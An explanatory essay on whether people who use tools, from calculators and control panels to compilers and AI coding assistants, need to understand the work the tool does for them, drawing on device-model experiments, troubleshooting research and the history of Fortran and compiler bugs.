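# Do tool users need to understand the layer beneath? Skill, error-checking and dependence on automation

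## What it means to use a tool without knowing what lies beneath it

Most people who use a tool could not do by hand what the tool does. Few people who use a calculator's square-root key can extract a root on paper, and few programmers can write the machine instructions their programs turn into. Teachers, engineers and psychologists have argued for decades over whether this matters, and in particular whether people should learn to do a job themselves before letting a tool do it. The argument has intensified now that AI systems write essays and whole programs on request, because schools and universities teach students to do this work.

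Two older cases keep coming up in the argument, and people usually take opposite lessons from them.

School algebra is one example. A computer algebra system is software that manipulates formulas symbolically, for example to solve an equation or find an integral. Strickland and Al-Jumeily, in *Should students do algebra when computer algebra systems can do it*, note that UK schools thought children should be able to calculate for themselves before relying on electronic devices. Some teachers apply the same rule to algebra. *Teaching Linear Algebra in a Mechanized Mathematical Environment* (2023) describes a university course in which students may not use the software's Determinant command while they are learning what a determinant is (a number computed from a square table of numbers). Once they understand the idea, they may use the command in every later topic. Mısır (2026), in *Foundations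 Before Tools*, argues that just as students learn multiplication by hand before they get a calculator, they should show that they understand programming logic before they let an AI write code. Mısır asks how they would otherwise learn to judge whether the answer makes sense.

The other case is assembly language, a readable notation for the instructions that a processor carries out. Programmers once wrote in it, but now they write in high-level languages and a compiler translates their code into machine code. Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, remembers older coders who at first inspected the assembly their tools produced and eventually stopped looking. Very few newcomers learned assembly. Dash thinks AI may repeat the pattern one level up, with people writing specifications and tests and never reading the code in between. The software engineer Hal Berenson goes further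 in *98% of Developers can’t program a computer* (Hal2020, 2026). He argues that the industry has been trying to reduce the need for programming since the 1950s, so there is little reason to be upset when AI reduces it again.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from each case. In *The ChatAlgebra Educational Revolution*, Roschelle concludes from school algebra that pupils should have symbolic tools in lessons and exams. In his essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky concludes that programmers still have to learn what their tools hide. Jackson (2025), in *LLMs are not calculators*, thinks neither comparison fits large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Calculators took over a narrow skill that most people could live without, while a language model will write for its user. A language model also uses general knowledge to fill the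 gaps in vague instructions, which a compiler does not do.

The algebra rule rests on the premise that practice by hand teaches users something they will want later. The assembly story rests on the premise that users lose little without such practice, or that a few specialists can preserve the knowledge for everyone else. Either premise could be true of one use of a tool and false of another, as the example of a pocket calculator shows.

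### The percent key

A sweater costs $72 and the shop adds 5% sales tax. The shopper types 72 + 5 % = and gets 75.6. In Microsoft's *How does the calculator percent key work?* (2008), the Windows engineer Raymond Chen uses this example to explain what happens in between. When the shopper presses %, the calculator multiplies the two numbers entered so far and divides by 100, which gives 72 × 5 ÷ 100 = 3.6. It then replaces the 5 with 3.6. When the shopper presses =, it adds 72 and 3.6.

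The calculator is the tool, and the *layer beneath* is the multiplying, dividing and adding it does for its user, along with the knowledge someone would need to do this work without it. The % key is an *abstraction*, an interface that lets the shopper get the answer without that knowledge. A *specification* states what a correct output must satisfy and leaves open how to produce it. For A + B % the specification is A × (1 + B/100), so a calculator that multiplied 72 by 1.05 would meet it as well as Chen's does.

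Programmers rely on this separation all the time. *Procedures Functions as Black-Box Abstractions*, a textbook passage from SICP Comparison Edition, states that users should not need to know how a function works internally to use it. One of its examples is a function that squares a number by taking its logarithm, doubling the logarithm and converting back. For 3 the function gives 9, apart from some rounding, just as multiplying 3 by itself would. For −3 it fails in ordinary arithmetic, because negative numbers have no real logarithm.

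In a Joel on Software essay, Spolsky says an abstraction *leaks* when the layer it is meant to hide still affects the result, and he proposes as a law that all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree. The percent key leaks when someone who wants five percent of 500 types 500 × 5 % = and gets 12,500. The calculator has followed its usual steps: it computes 500 × 5 ÷ 100 = 25, replaces the 5 with 25, and multiplies 500 by 25.

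Microsoft's support article *Incorrect Calculator Results Using Percent Key* lists 12,500 as a wrong result for a similar sequence of keys and gives 525 as the expected one. Chen, however, says the key behaves as designed, and that the designers had in mind shoppers, who add and subtract percentages but hardly ever multiply by them. KCalc, the KDE software project's calculator, follows a different rule, under which 42 × 3 % gives 1.26 and 500 × 5 % would give 25. Which program is right depends on the specification rather than on arithmetic, and a user who has never seen a specification is guessing what the key is for.

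### Four things understanding could be for

To *operate* the percent key, the shopper has to know what to type and in what order. Being able to multiply doesn't help, even when the sequence is awkward. On Chen's calculator, you find five percent of 500 by typing 500 + 5 % and reading off the 25 without pressing =. Nobody could work that out just from understanding percentages. A user needs to know the rule built into the calculator or have the steps written down.

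*Noticing* a wrong output takes a different ability, a rough sense of how large the answer should be. Five percent of 500 has to be a small part of 500, so the shopper can see that 12,500 is wrong without multiplying anything. But this check can miss small errors. If she types 6 instead of 5, the sweater comes to $76.32 instead of $75.60, and both look like reasonable prices for a $72 sweater with tax. To catch that mistake, she would have to check what she typed or redo the calculation.

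She may also need to *recover* when the tool fails. If only the % key sticks, she can type 72 × 1.05, provided she knows that adding 5% means multiplying by 1.05. If the battery dies, she needs a pencil: 72 × 5 is 360, a hundredth of that is 3.60, and the total is 75.60. This is the first time she needs to be able to calculate by hand, and even then she could borrow a phone. Much of the case in the Joel on Software essay concerns recovery. Spolsky would like to teach new programmers only the convenient code-generating tools, but he doesn't, because if anything went wrong they would have no idea what had happened or how to recover. How much this matters depends on how long the user can wait and who else is around to help.

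The last use is *improving* on what the tool does, which can help even when the tool never fails. Say the shop takes 20% off before it adds the tax. The keys 72 − 20 % + 5 % = correctly give 60.48. Someone who sees that this is 72 × 0.80 × 1.05 can combine the last two factors into 0.84 and price each item in the shop with one multiplication. Programmers who still write assembly are mostly improving on a tool that already works. Dash describes a small group of experts who tuned code by hand to get extreme performance out of game consoles, even though they had no complaint about the compiler's correctness.

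A cashier needs to operate the till and notice when it goes wrong, but can leave recovery to a technician, who may never ring up a sale. So "you don't need to understand it" can be good advice about operating a tool but bad advice about repairing it. If an experiment shows that untrained people can operate a device well, we still don't know whether they would notice it going wrong.

### Knowing what a percentage is and knowing how to work one out

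Glancing at 12,500 and working out the sum on paper draw on different kinds of knowledge. In *Not a One-Way Street*, Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star (2015) define conceptual knowledge as knowledge of abstract and general principles, and procedural knowledge as knowledge of procedures, or series of steps toward a goal. Conceptual knowledge includes knowing that a percentage is a number of parts in a hundred and that 5% of a price must be far smaller than the price, while procedural knowledge includes knowing how to do long multiplication.

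They also explain how to tell the two apart in a test. A procedural question is of a familiar type, such as 5% of 72. A conceptual question has to be unfamiliar enough that the person can't answer it by running a known routine. One might ask someone who has only ever worked out single percentages whether a price that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends up where it began. (It doesn't: 100 becomes 110, and then 99.)

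Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, comes close to concluding that tool users can keep the concepts and drop the procedures. A child who adds 53 and 71 on a calculator no longer needs the carrying method or the pencil, but still has to judge that 124 is a reasonable answer and 12.4 is not. Jackson likewise holds that estimating was always a separate ability from computing and that calculators never replaced it.

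In PragDave's *Should People Learning to Code Use AI?*, the programmer Dave Thomas disagrees about where such judgment comes from. Thomas does not much care whether everyone knows seven times nine. He thinks children should learn arithmetic because numbers are the first step toward a feel for ratios, percentages and compound growth, and that people without that feel make bad decisions. If Thomas is right, a pupil who skips the procedure may never learn the concept that was supposed to remain after a tool took over the procedure.

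The review by Rittle-Johnson and colleagues supports part of this. They conclude that conceptual and procedural knowledge each help the other grow, though some kinds of practice with procedures build conceptual knowledge much better than others. But they found no study that compared teaching concepts before procedures with teaching the same material in the reverse order. Engelhardt presents the calculator example confidently, but still makes physics students write a fifteen-line simulation by hand before they delegate such work to an AI, and admits that nobody has tested whether such a short exercise is enough.

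### Losing a skill, never having it, and trusting the tool too much

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill, such as long multiplication, because a tool now does the work. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, distinguish it from what they call upskilling inhibition, in which reliance on AI takes away the chance to develop a skill, especially for trainees. According to UW–Madison's *Questions on AI in education* (2026), medical educators also call this "never-skilling", and use "mis-skilling" for learning the wrong lessons from a flawed tool. A child who learned about percentages only from Chen's calculator, and concluded that five percent of 500 is 12,500, would be mis-skilled.

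A retired bookkeeper and a ten-year-old might get the same poor mark on an arithmetic test taken without a calculator. Their *unassisted performance*, meaning how well they do the task without the tool, is then identical, but the bookkeeper has lost a skill that the child never learned. A researcher could detect the bookkeeper's loss by comparing the mark with one from an old test. The child has no old test, so the researcher would need to compare the child with other children who had learned without a calculator. The two also need different remedies, practice for the bookkeeper and teaching for the child.

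The algebra rule is about people who have yet to learn the skill, not people who have lost it. Most programmers likewise never learned assembly, although some older coders who stopped looking at it may well have gone rusty.

*Overreliance* means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. It describes how a person treats a particular answer, regardless of their ability. The bookkeeper in her prime could have copied 12,500 into a ledger without checking it, and someone who forgot long multiplication forty years ago can still reject the same number. ICENet Blog's *Deskilling and Automation Bias* (2025), written for teachers in the health professions, divides the resulting errors into acting on a wrong suggestion and failing to act because the system gave no prompt. The percent key can lead only to the first kind of error, since nobody relies on it for alerts. Trusting a tool that is right is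 not overreliance, however little the user understands, though the user may still lose a skill as a result.

### The two positions

People who want users to learn the layer beneath tend to point to what happens when something goes wrong. In the Joel on Software essay, Spolsky argues that abstractions save working time but not learning time, because each one eventually leaks and the user has to learn what it was hiding. In the PragDave post, Thomas argues that to use AI well you pretty much have to know what it is doing for you. You have to picture the structure of the program and foresee problems, an ability that comes from making mistakes by hand. He makes an exception for anyone who just wants a quick working version of an idea, as long as they accept that they won't know why if problems appear later. Neither Spolsky nor Thomas wants people to give up the tools. Ayende's *Learning to code,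 1990s vs 2026* calls refusing AI tools a kind of malpractice, and advises new developers to use them but also to "go down a layer" regularly, for instance by setting up a server themselves.

People who think users can skip the layer beneath argue that the time could be put to better use. In a talk on mathematics teaching, Conrad Wolfram (2010) called calculating a means to an end and wanted computers to do it, so that the subject could become both more practical and more conceptual. Roschelle estimates that American schools spend about four years on algebra, often without success, and suggests that symbolic tools might halve that, though pupils would still need to understand how and why algebra works. Dash expects programmers to put their effort into specifications and tests, including tests by a named person who answers for the result. In the Hal2020 post, Berenson asks an AI chatbot to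 write a lock manager, the part of a database that controls who may change what at the same time. He had once written one by hand with no model to copy. He had to ask the chatbot for the features and optimizations, and he still regards himself as the creator, "just at a different level of abstraction".

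## Does knowing how a device works help people operate it?

People have two conflicting strong intuitions about this question. One is that someone who knows how a machine works inside will learn it faster and use it better. The other, drawn from everyday experience with the telephone, is that people can use a device without this knowledge. Very few people understand the extremely complicated network behind the telephone, yet almost everybody can place a call, even an international one, with very little instruction. The psychologists Kieras and Bovair (1983) contrasted these intuitions in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* and ran two experiments to find out when knowing how a device works helps people operate it.

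They call a user's knowledge of a machine's internal parts, and of how those parts affect one another, a *device model*. Having a device model is different from being able to do the machine's work oneself. A person can know the rule built into Chen's percent key and be bad at multiplication, or the reverse. So experiments on device models test whether it helps to know how a tool works, but not whether it helps to have practiced the tool's job by hand.

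### The phaser bank

Kieras and Bovair built a small control panel with a power switch, a three-position selector, two push buttons and four lights. Forty people, in two groups of 20, learned to make one of the lights flash. One group, the rote group, learned only which controls to use and in what order.

The model group first learned that the panel fired the phasers (beam weapons) of the starship Enterprise, from the television series *Star Trek*, and studied a diagram of the parts behind it. Power flows from the ship into an energy booster, then into a main and a secondary accumulator, which store it. The selector picks one accumulator, and that accumulator's button sends its energy to the phasers. One light shows that the ship is supplying power, a second that the booster is working, and a third that the main accumulator is working. A fourth flashes when the phasers fire. The secondary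 accumulator has no light. The lesson included very little about how each part worked. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the lesson before going on.

Both groups then had identical training in ten procedures. Two were for firing normally, one from each accumulator, and eight were for when parts had failed. Depending on the failure, the operator could either still fire by switching to the other accumulator or only report a fault and shut down. The experimenters deliberately made four of the procedures wasteful. For a dead booster, they taught seven steps, including selecting an accumulator and pressing its button. But nothing can fire without the booster, and a dead booster's light stays dark when the power comes on. An operator who knows what the light means can report the fault immediately and finish in four steps.

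Everyone took a test right after training, a second in which they were asked to shorten the procedures if they could, and a third about a week later.

| | Rote group | Model group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 s | 194 s |
| Correct, all three tests together | 67% | 80% |
| Correct after a week | 71% | 79% |
| Shortcuts taken after a week, where one existed | 16% | 48% |
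| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 s | 16.8 s |

Kieras and Bovair put the typical improvement at about 20%, though the gain in shortcuts was much larger. When they asked for shortcuts in the second test, the rote group's accuracy fell from 70% to about 60%, apparently because trying to improve on the procedures confused people. The model group's accuracy hardly changed.

The benefit varied a lot between procedures. After a week, 95% of the rote group's attempts at normal firing from the main accumulator were correct, against 99% of the model group's, so the device model made almost no difference to the most routine job on the panel. When the secondary accumulator had failed and the operator had to switch to the main one, the figures were 63% and 100%. The savings in training were just as uneven, with a reliable difference in learning time for only three of the ten procedures: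 the first one, and the two in which people first met a failed accumulator.

Learning the model took 1,141 seconds on average and saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so the model group spent roughly six minutes more in all. In a later summary, *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions*, Kieras (1985) calls the two times roughly equal. This understates the difference, though he also points out that nobody had tried to make the lesson efficient.

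Knowing the model also led to some mistakes. The operator never pressed the firing button in 28% of the model group's errors, compared with 5% of the rote group's. These operators had wrongly concluded that the device could not fire, and reported a fault without trying. Kieras and Bovair cite this against the suspicion that *Star Trek* simply made the model group more motivated, since motivation should not make any kind of error more common.

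Both groups also did badly when the phasers had failed. The main accumulator's light was on, so the accumulator was fine and there was no point in trying the other one, but most people tried it anyway. The model group had learned everything they needed to work this out, but after a week they handled the situation correctly only 11% of the time, against 21% for the rote group. The strict scoring counted an unnecessary step as an error even if the operator then reported the fault. Still, it seems that people can pass a quiz on a device model and then not use the model.

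### Working out the steps

Kieras and Bovair proposed that a model of the device helps because people use it to infer the steps of a procedure, which is a more specific claim than that it makes the procedure more meaningful. Someone who forgets the next step can work it out from the model, whereas a rote learner has only memory to rely on. If they are right, the model's advantage should be obvious when people aren't taught the steps.

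In their second experiment, ten students, five with the model and five without, had to discover the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The model group found their first firing procedure in 7.4 actions on average, where the minimum was 7. Four of the five students without the model started with the other procedure, which takes 5 actions, and needed 26. On the first malfunction, the model group averaged 9.8 actions and the other group 46.6.

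The model group explained their choices by where the power was going. One tried to fire before switching the power on because, he said, he wanted to see whether the accumulators still held a charge. The rote group worked along the panel from left to right or tried every combination. Three suspected the experimenters of tricking them, and some complained that the device was random.

By their third run through the malfunctions, though, the rote group needed only 8.2 actions, about the same as the model group on their second run. They reached that level by trial and error, on a panel where wrong guesses did no harm. In the instructions, the experimenters had also told the rote group that they expected trial and error, which may have exaggerated the difference between the two groups' methods.

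The lesson on the phaser bank had combined an exciting story, some invented physics and a description of which part connects to which. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated them. One group of students got the connections without the story, with the phaser bank renamed a "pulser" and the accumulators "activators". A second group got a long account of the invented physics but nothing about the controls. A third got both the story and the connections, and a fourth got neither.

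Students who knew the connections needed an average of 6.3 actions to work out a procedure, whether or not they had also learned the physics. Those who didn't know the connections needed 21.0. Among these, students who had learned the physics averaged 17.7 actions and those who had learned nothing averaged 24.3. Kieras found no reliable effect of learning the physics, but with only five people in each of these two groups, he could easily have missed a modest one. The effect of knowing the connections is far too large for the small sample to cast doubt on it.

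Kieras also wrote a computer program to show how someone could infer the steps. The program starts with the diagram, stored as a list of connections, and some rules about how power flows. It looks for a path from the power source to the phasers, lists the switch settings that open the path, and carries them out. If the phasers do not fire, it uses the lights to locate the broken part and looks for another path. The points where the program had to do more reasoning matched the students' longer pauses reasonably well.

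Kieras and Bovair conclude that a device model helps if it connects the operator's goal to the controls closely enough for the operator to work out which control to use next. The model can therefore be very shallow, since an operator doesn't need to know how an accumulator stores energy in order to select one. It is also useless to an operator who has no need to infer anything. Telephone users can do without a model because the procedures for making a call are few and fairly obvious.

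Some procedures can't be inferred from any model of how a device works. Kieras gives the example of a word processor that closes when the user types EUN. A designer chose those letters arbitrarily, so knowing computer science wouldn't help a user work them out.

On this account, a device model should help when someone meets an unfamiliar machine, wants to do something new with a familiar one, has to work around a fault, looks for a quicker method or returns after a long break. These situations mostly involve recovering from a problem or improving on a method. The phaser bank experiment did not test whether people notice errors, because every failure was obvious from the light not flashing. Spotting a wrong answer on a calculator is a different task, because the wrong number looks much like the right one.

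### Routine problems and new ones

If device models help people infer steps, they should matter more for new problems than for practiced ones. Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran tested this in the early 1980s with a stack calculator. To add 3 and 4, the user types 3, presses Enter, types 4 and presses +. The calculator keeps numbers in a pile, or stack, and each operation takes the top two and puts the result back. One group of students learned step-by-step key sequences for standard calculations. The other group's instructions explained how the stack and the calculator's other internal stores worked.

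According to *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a 1987 report for the US National Research Council, the groups did equally well on standard problems and the model group did better on new ones. This may be because students who memorize key sequences need one that fits the problem, while those who understand the stack can work out a new sequence. For example, a student who knows that one result stays on the stack while the next is being calculated can solve (3 + 4) × (5 + 6) by doing the first sum, then the second, then pressing ×, even without having seen a problem of that form.

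This result agrees well with the phaser bank results, which showed almost no difference in normal firing but a large one when there were faults. However, the 1987 report is not entirely reliable, because it also states that Kieras and Bovair found no benefit from their model, when in fact they did.

Studies of computer software have given more mixed results. Kieras writes that attempts to show a benefit from explaining how text editors work had almost all failed, and suggests that the explanations were not specific enough for users to work out the actual commands. He counts an experiment by Foss, Smith and Rosson among the failures, but *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* reports that what seems to be the same experiment led to better learning in less time.

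The 1987 report also describes a study by Schlager and Ogden, who taught students to write database queries using either a model of the system or a plain method. Each kind of teaching sped up learning for the types of query it fitted, and students had difficulty with queries that fitted neither. If the description is right, a device model prepares people for problems whose solutions follow from it, rather than for new problems in general.

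Many people manage to use a device with a wrong model of how it works, or several. Richard Mayer and Piraye Bayman asked students who were experienced calculator users to predict what the display would show after various key presses. Some thought the calculator worked out a result as soon as they pressed a number key, others after an operation key such as plus, and others only after the equals key. Donald Norman watched people press the clear key several times when once would have been enough. These beliefs rarely cause problems in everyday sums, so users have little reason to correct them.

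### How much is just resemblance?

People who operate a new device have usually used something like it before, and this experience may explain much of what looks like understanding. In *Procedures are Only Skin Deep*, O'Reilly and Dixon (1999) had 24 students learn four tasks on simulated consoles for a weather-monitoring device, and then learn a second version of each. Every task required clicking six of ten buttons in the right order. The second version kept the same underlying procedure but used different words, so buttons labeled STORE, TRANSFER and INNER might become MEMORY, MOVE and CENTRAL.

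The surface of the second console varied. It could have the same logo, lettering and style of meter as the first, or different ones, and its buttons could be in the same places or in new ones. Keeping the same appearance and keeping the same layout each helped the students learn the second version, appearance somewhat more than layout. Neither should have mattered if the students had carried over only the meaning of the procedure.

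O'Reilly and Dixon measured the help as the logarithm of N₁/N₂, where N₁ is the number of errors a student made in learning the first version and N₂ the number in learning the second. The two effects added on this scale, which means that their effects on the number of errors multiplied. If the familiar appearance cut errors to a half and the familiar layout cut them to two-thirds, both together would cut them to a third.

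O'Reilly and Dixon explain this with a small model of learning. If r is the chance of guessing a step correctly and s is the chance of learning it on any one attempt, the expected number of errors on that step is (1 − r)/s, and its logarithm is ln(1 − r) − ln s. Better guessing changes only the first term and faster learning changes only the second, so their effects on the logarithm add. The researchers think a familiar appearance improves guesses by reminding people what sort of step should come next, and a familiar layout speeds up learning by letting people carry over the old sequence of positions.

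They offer this as another explanation of the phaser-bank results. People may mainly draw on specific memories of earlier procedures, and a device model may help only by improving their guesses. They think the layout effect has nothing to do with knowing how the device works. But they never gave anyone a device model, and their consoles had no inner workings to learn, so the experiment can't show that such a model adds little. It does show that people who operate a new machine smoothly may be recognizing it rather than reasoning about it.

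Experts also rely on a device's resemblance to ones they know, and it can mislead them. Kieras asked people with years of experience in electronics to describe various devices. A signal generator confused one participant because its output sockets were on the left of the panel, where most equipment has its inputs.

### Theory and repair

Technicians who maintain equipment often start with courses in electricity, heat or mechanics, on the assumption that they need to understand the principles behind the machine. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, looked for evidence that this works and found hardly any. In several studies of process control (keeping an industrial plant running steadily), teaching theory did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse. Scores on theory tests also did not predict who would control the process well.

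Studies of electronic fault-finding found much the same. Williams and Whitmore tested missile technicians straight after training, when they knew the most theory but were worst at finding faults. Three years later, the same technicians knew the least theory and were best at finding faults. They had spent those years working on the equipment, so the result doesn't show that theory hurt them, but it does show that they improved while forgetting it. In a review of seven such studies, Foley found that scores on tests of theory and job knowledge did not correlate with performance on the job. Overall, written procedures served people at least as well as principles, or procedures and principles together. Morris and Rouse reached similar conclusions in a separate review of troubleshooting research the same year.

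Kieras would predict much of this. He argues that a technician repairing a complex system usually has to find and replace the faulty module, and finds it by tracing power or signals from one module to the next until they stop. This requires knowing how the modules are connected. Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance, becomes useful only when someone has to find a single bad component. A theory course therefore teaches the equivalent of the energon rings in his experiment, when technicians need the equivalent of the diagram.

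One of the studies is harder to explain this way. Schorgmayer and Swanson gave maintenance technicians an account of how the system worked, which sounds closer to a device model than to a physics lesson, but it helped them no more than procedural guidance did. A device model may add little when people have good procedures. The phaser-bank experiments could not have shown this, because many of the model group's gains in the first experiment came from procedures that the experimenters had made wasteful, and the rote group in the second had no procedures at all.

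Rouse and Morris suspect that trainees often learn principles in a form they cannot use, so they do not conclude that principles are worthless. They cite experiments on puzzles and mathematics in which people applied what they had learned only after someone told them it was relevant. They also note that nobody can write a procedure for an unforeseen fault. A device model should be most valuable for such faults, but a toy panel provides the least evidence about them. The phaser bank had four parts that could fail, a diagram that fitted on one sheet, and lights that were always accurate. Kieras and Bovair warn that a very complex system may need a model so complicated that learning it brings no advantage.

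In another study, which came closer to real equipment, Kieras had electronics experts and ordinary students operate devices ranging from a portable radio to a laboratory stimulator that was new even to the experts. The experts were about a third faster overall. When they worked from memory, they seldom followed a fixed sequence. They seemed to know what conditions the machine had to satisfy and moved the controls until it did, often with more movements than necessary. This was inefficient on familiar machines, but it let them operate some completely new ones without instructions.

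Their knowledge also made some of the experts overconfident. Many of them tried to use the stimulator after reading only a statement of the task, plugged a lamp into the wrong socket and spent a long time trying to make it work. With unfamiliar devices, people who could choose how much of the instructions to read sometimes took 39% to 71% longer than people who had to follow every step. Kieras advises drilling fixed procedures into someone who will operate one machine under stress, and teaching the general constraints to someone who will maintain many different machines.

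## Why most programmers can ignore machine code

A C programmer may never have seen the instructions her processor runs. The compiler translates the text of her program, called source code, into instructions for a particular kind of processor.

The following C function adds a 25% tip to a restaurant bill in whole dollars. ("Unsigned" means that a number can't be negative.)

```
unsigned with_tip(unsigned bill) {
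    unsigned tip = bill / 4;
    return bill + tip;
}
```

For an ordinary PC, a compiler with its optimizations switched on can reduce this to four instructions, shown here in assembly with a note on each:

```
mov eax, edi     copy the bill into eax
shr eax, 2       shift eax two binary places to the right
add eax, edi     add the bill to eax
ret              return, leaving the result in eax
```

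The names eax and edi refer to registers, which are storage slots inside the processor. The compiler has replaced the division with a shift, because processors shift faster than they divide. Shifting a binary number two places to the right drops its last two digits, which divides it by four. A bill of 20 is 10100 in binary. Dropping two digits leaves 101, which is 5, and the function returns 25. The variable called tip no longer has its own place in memory.

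So a compiler doesn't have to preserve the programmer's steps. It has to preserve what someone outside the program could observe. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, counts as observable whether the program finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", together with everything it reads in and sends out. Write S for the source program, C for the compiled one, and S ⇓ B for "S can run with behavior B". The guarantee is then

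S is safe ⇒ (for every B, C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B).

A program is safe if it can never go wrong, for example by reading past the end of a list. The compiled version of a safe program must do only what the language definition allows the source to do. It need not show every behavior the definition allows, because the definition sometimes allows several. C, for instance, doesn't fix the order in which the parts of some expressions are evaluated, so the compiler can choose one.

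The formula doesn't cover programs that can go wrong, and it sets no limit on running time. A compiler that made every program a thousand times slower would satisfy it.

### Fortran and the people who doubted it

In the usual story, all programmers wrote machine code or assembly until compilers arrived in the 1950s, and compilers became standard despite resistance from proud experts. Haldar tells roughly this story in a blog post comparing it with the arrival of AI code generators.

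*The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), by John Backus, who led IBM's Fortran team, gives a more complicated account. Backus agrees that programmers did almost all their work in machine language or assembly before 1954. But many people then regarded assembly as "automatic programming", because it let them write names in place of numerical codes and addresses. By 1953, programmers at Los Alamos, MIT and elsewhere could also write for an imaginary computer that was easier to use than the real one, while a program called an interpreter carried out their instructions. At MIT, Laning and Zierler built a working compiler for algebraic formulas before Backus's team built theirs.

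These systems made the computer five or ten times slower. Users put up with this partly because the machines had no built-in floating-point arithmetic, the kind that handles numbers such as 3.14159. Programs spent most of their time in slow subroutines that did this arithmetic, so users hardly noticed waste elsewhere. IBM's next large computer, the 704, did floating-point arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster.

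Faster arithmetic made a compiler harder to sell because, as Backus puts it, the new machine left inefficiencies "nowhere to hide". Suppose each step of a calculation takes 10 units of time for arithmetic and 1 for bookkeeping, such as finding the next number in a table. An automatic system that triples the bookkeeping raises the total by 18%, from 11 to 13. If the arithmetic takes only 1 unit, the same waste doubles the total, from 2 to 4.

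Experienced programmers had good reasons to doubt that a machine could write efficient code. Every system they had tried was slow, including some advertised as having almost human abilities to understand the user. In late 1954 and early 1955, Backus and two colleagues described their plans to customers who had ordered a 704. Most listeners were skeptical, above all about efficiency.

Backus's team thought people might not adopt Fortran if its output ran only half as fast as hand-written code on an ordinary scientific program, so they aimed to come close to the speed of hand-written code on virtually every job. They therefore treated the compiler as the difficult part and, by Backus's account, made up the language as they went along. IBM had a strong financial motive to let them try, since programming and debugging accounted for as much as three-quarters of the cost of running a computer.

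IBM released the Fortran compiler in April 1957. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes one early job. A programmer took a one-day course, consulted the manual and wrote 47 Fortran statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The program gave wrong results, but he found the faulty Fortran statement by studying the output, without inspecting the computer's memory. He corrected it, recompiled, and got the right answer. He guessed that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging, and would not have made the program noticeably faster.

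The team chose this example themselves and warned that such examples seldom measure a system well. The example is still interesting because the programmer operated the machine, noticed a mistake and recovered from it entirely in Fortran. He could do this because the mistake was his and not the compiler's.

The compiler moved calculations out of loops and rearranged expressions in ways that, Backus writes, startled programmers who studied its output, even those who had built it. Whoever had written a section of the compiler could explain what it had done, but the others often would not have thought of it. By 1957, people who knew assembly very well were already accepting code that they could not easily follow.

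Programmers still wrote some code by hand. Haldar cites a 1958 survey as finding that Fortran produced over half of all the code running on IBM computers, but the figure in Backus's history covers only the 704, of which there were about 66. An April survey of 26 sites with a 704 found that over half used Fortran for more than half of their problems. *Transcript of Question and Answer Section* reports that at General Motors Research, the cost of recompiling usually ruled out programs longer than 300 or 400 statements until Fortran II let people compile a program in pieces. Fortran II also let them combine Fortran pieces with assembly ones, so a site could keep hand-written code where it mattered.

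Users still had to know a little about what the compiler did. Backus and Heising (1964) write in *FORTRAN* that the compiler's output usually compared well with hand-coded programs as long as the user wrote loops with the DO statement. Backus's history explains that the compiler could find the quick way to step through a table only when a DO statement controlled the position in the table. The quick way gets each address by adding a constant to the last one, instead of working it out from scratch. A loop written another way therefore gave the same answers more slowly.

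### What lets users stop looking

Efficiency gave people a reason to use compilers, but they could stop inspecting the output only because several other things were also true.

One reason is that programmers can find out what a program should do without consulting the compiler. The first Fortran manual described the language in 21 pages, plus 11 on input and output. With a *specification* like this, a user whose program goes wrong can determine whether she or the compiler is at fault. The people who typed 500 × 5 % on Chen's calculator had no such specification.

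Compilers are also repeatable. The same source and settings should produce a program that behaves the same way, so earlier test results remain valid. Leroy points out that testing runs the compiled program, not the source. A good set of tests should therefore expose the compiler's errors as well as the programmer's, even if the programmer can't read assembly. But he adds that errors introduced by a compiler are notoriously hard to track down.

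Errors must also be rare, and they become rare because so many people use the same compiler. In 1957 the Fortran team received a stream of bug reports by telegram, letter and phone. Whoever had written the faulty section tracked down the bug, and the team sent corrections to every site. This went on until late summer. The two main open-source C compilers, GCC and LLVM, are corrected in much the same way on a larger scale. *Toward Understanding Compiler Bugs in GCC and LLVM*, by Sun, Le and colleagues, covers about 50,000 bugs and 30,000 fixes from more than a decade of work on them. New programmers benefit from the fixes to bugs that earlier users ran into.

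These conditions support one another. Without a specification, nobody could say whether a surprising result was a bug, and if the compiler behaved differently each time, the specialists could not reproduce the bug to fix it. The specialists also need reports from other users to learn about rare faults.

Some programmers can't safely ignore machine code. Leroy describes developers of safety-critical software who switch off all the compiler's optimizations and review the assembly by hand, because they can't rely on tests alone to find a rare error that might kill someone.

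### Bugs in the compiler

Spolsky's law that every non-trivial abstraction leaks holds for compilers, though some of the leaks are small. The most direct kind is when the compiler produces the wrong instructions for a correct program. Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years looking for such errors with a tool called Csmith (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011).

Csmith generates random C programs, each with exactly one correct result. A second program compiles each one with several compilers, runs the compiled versions and compares the numbers they print. If one version's number differs from the rest, its compiler is probably wrong, so nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. The method would miss an error that all the compilers shared, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output.

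They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, meaning they were serious enough to hold up a release. Every compiler the team tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, the version of GCC shipped with a release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, with the two numbers stored in different formats, and the function returned true. Programmers who suspect the compiler often switch off its optimizations, but this bug appeared at every optimization setting. The team found 4 bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM that appeared with optimization off.

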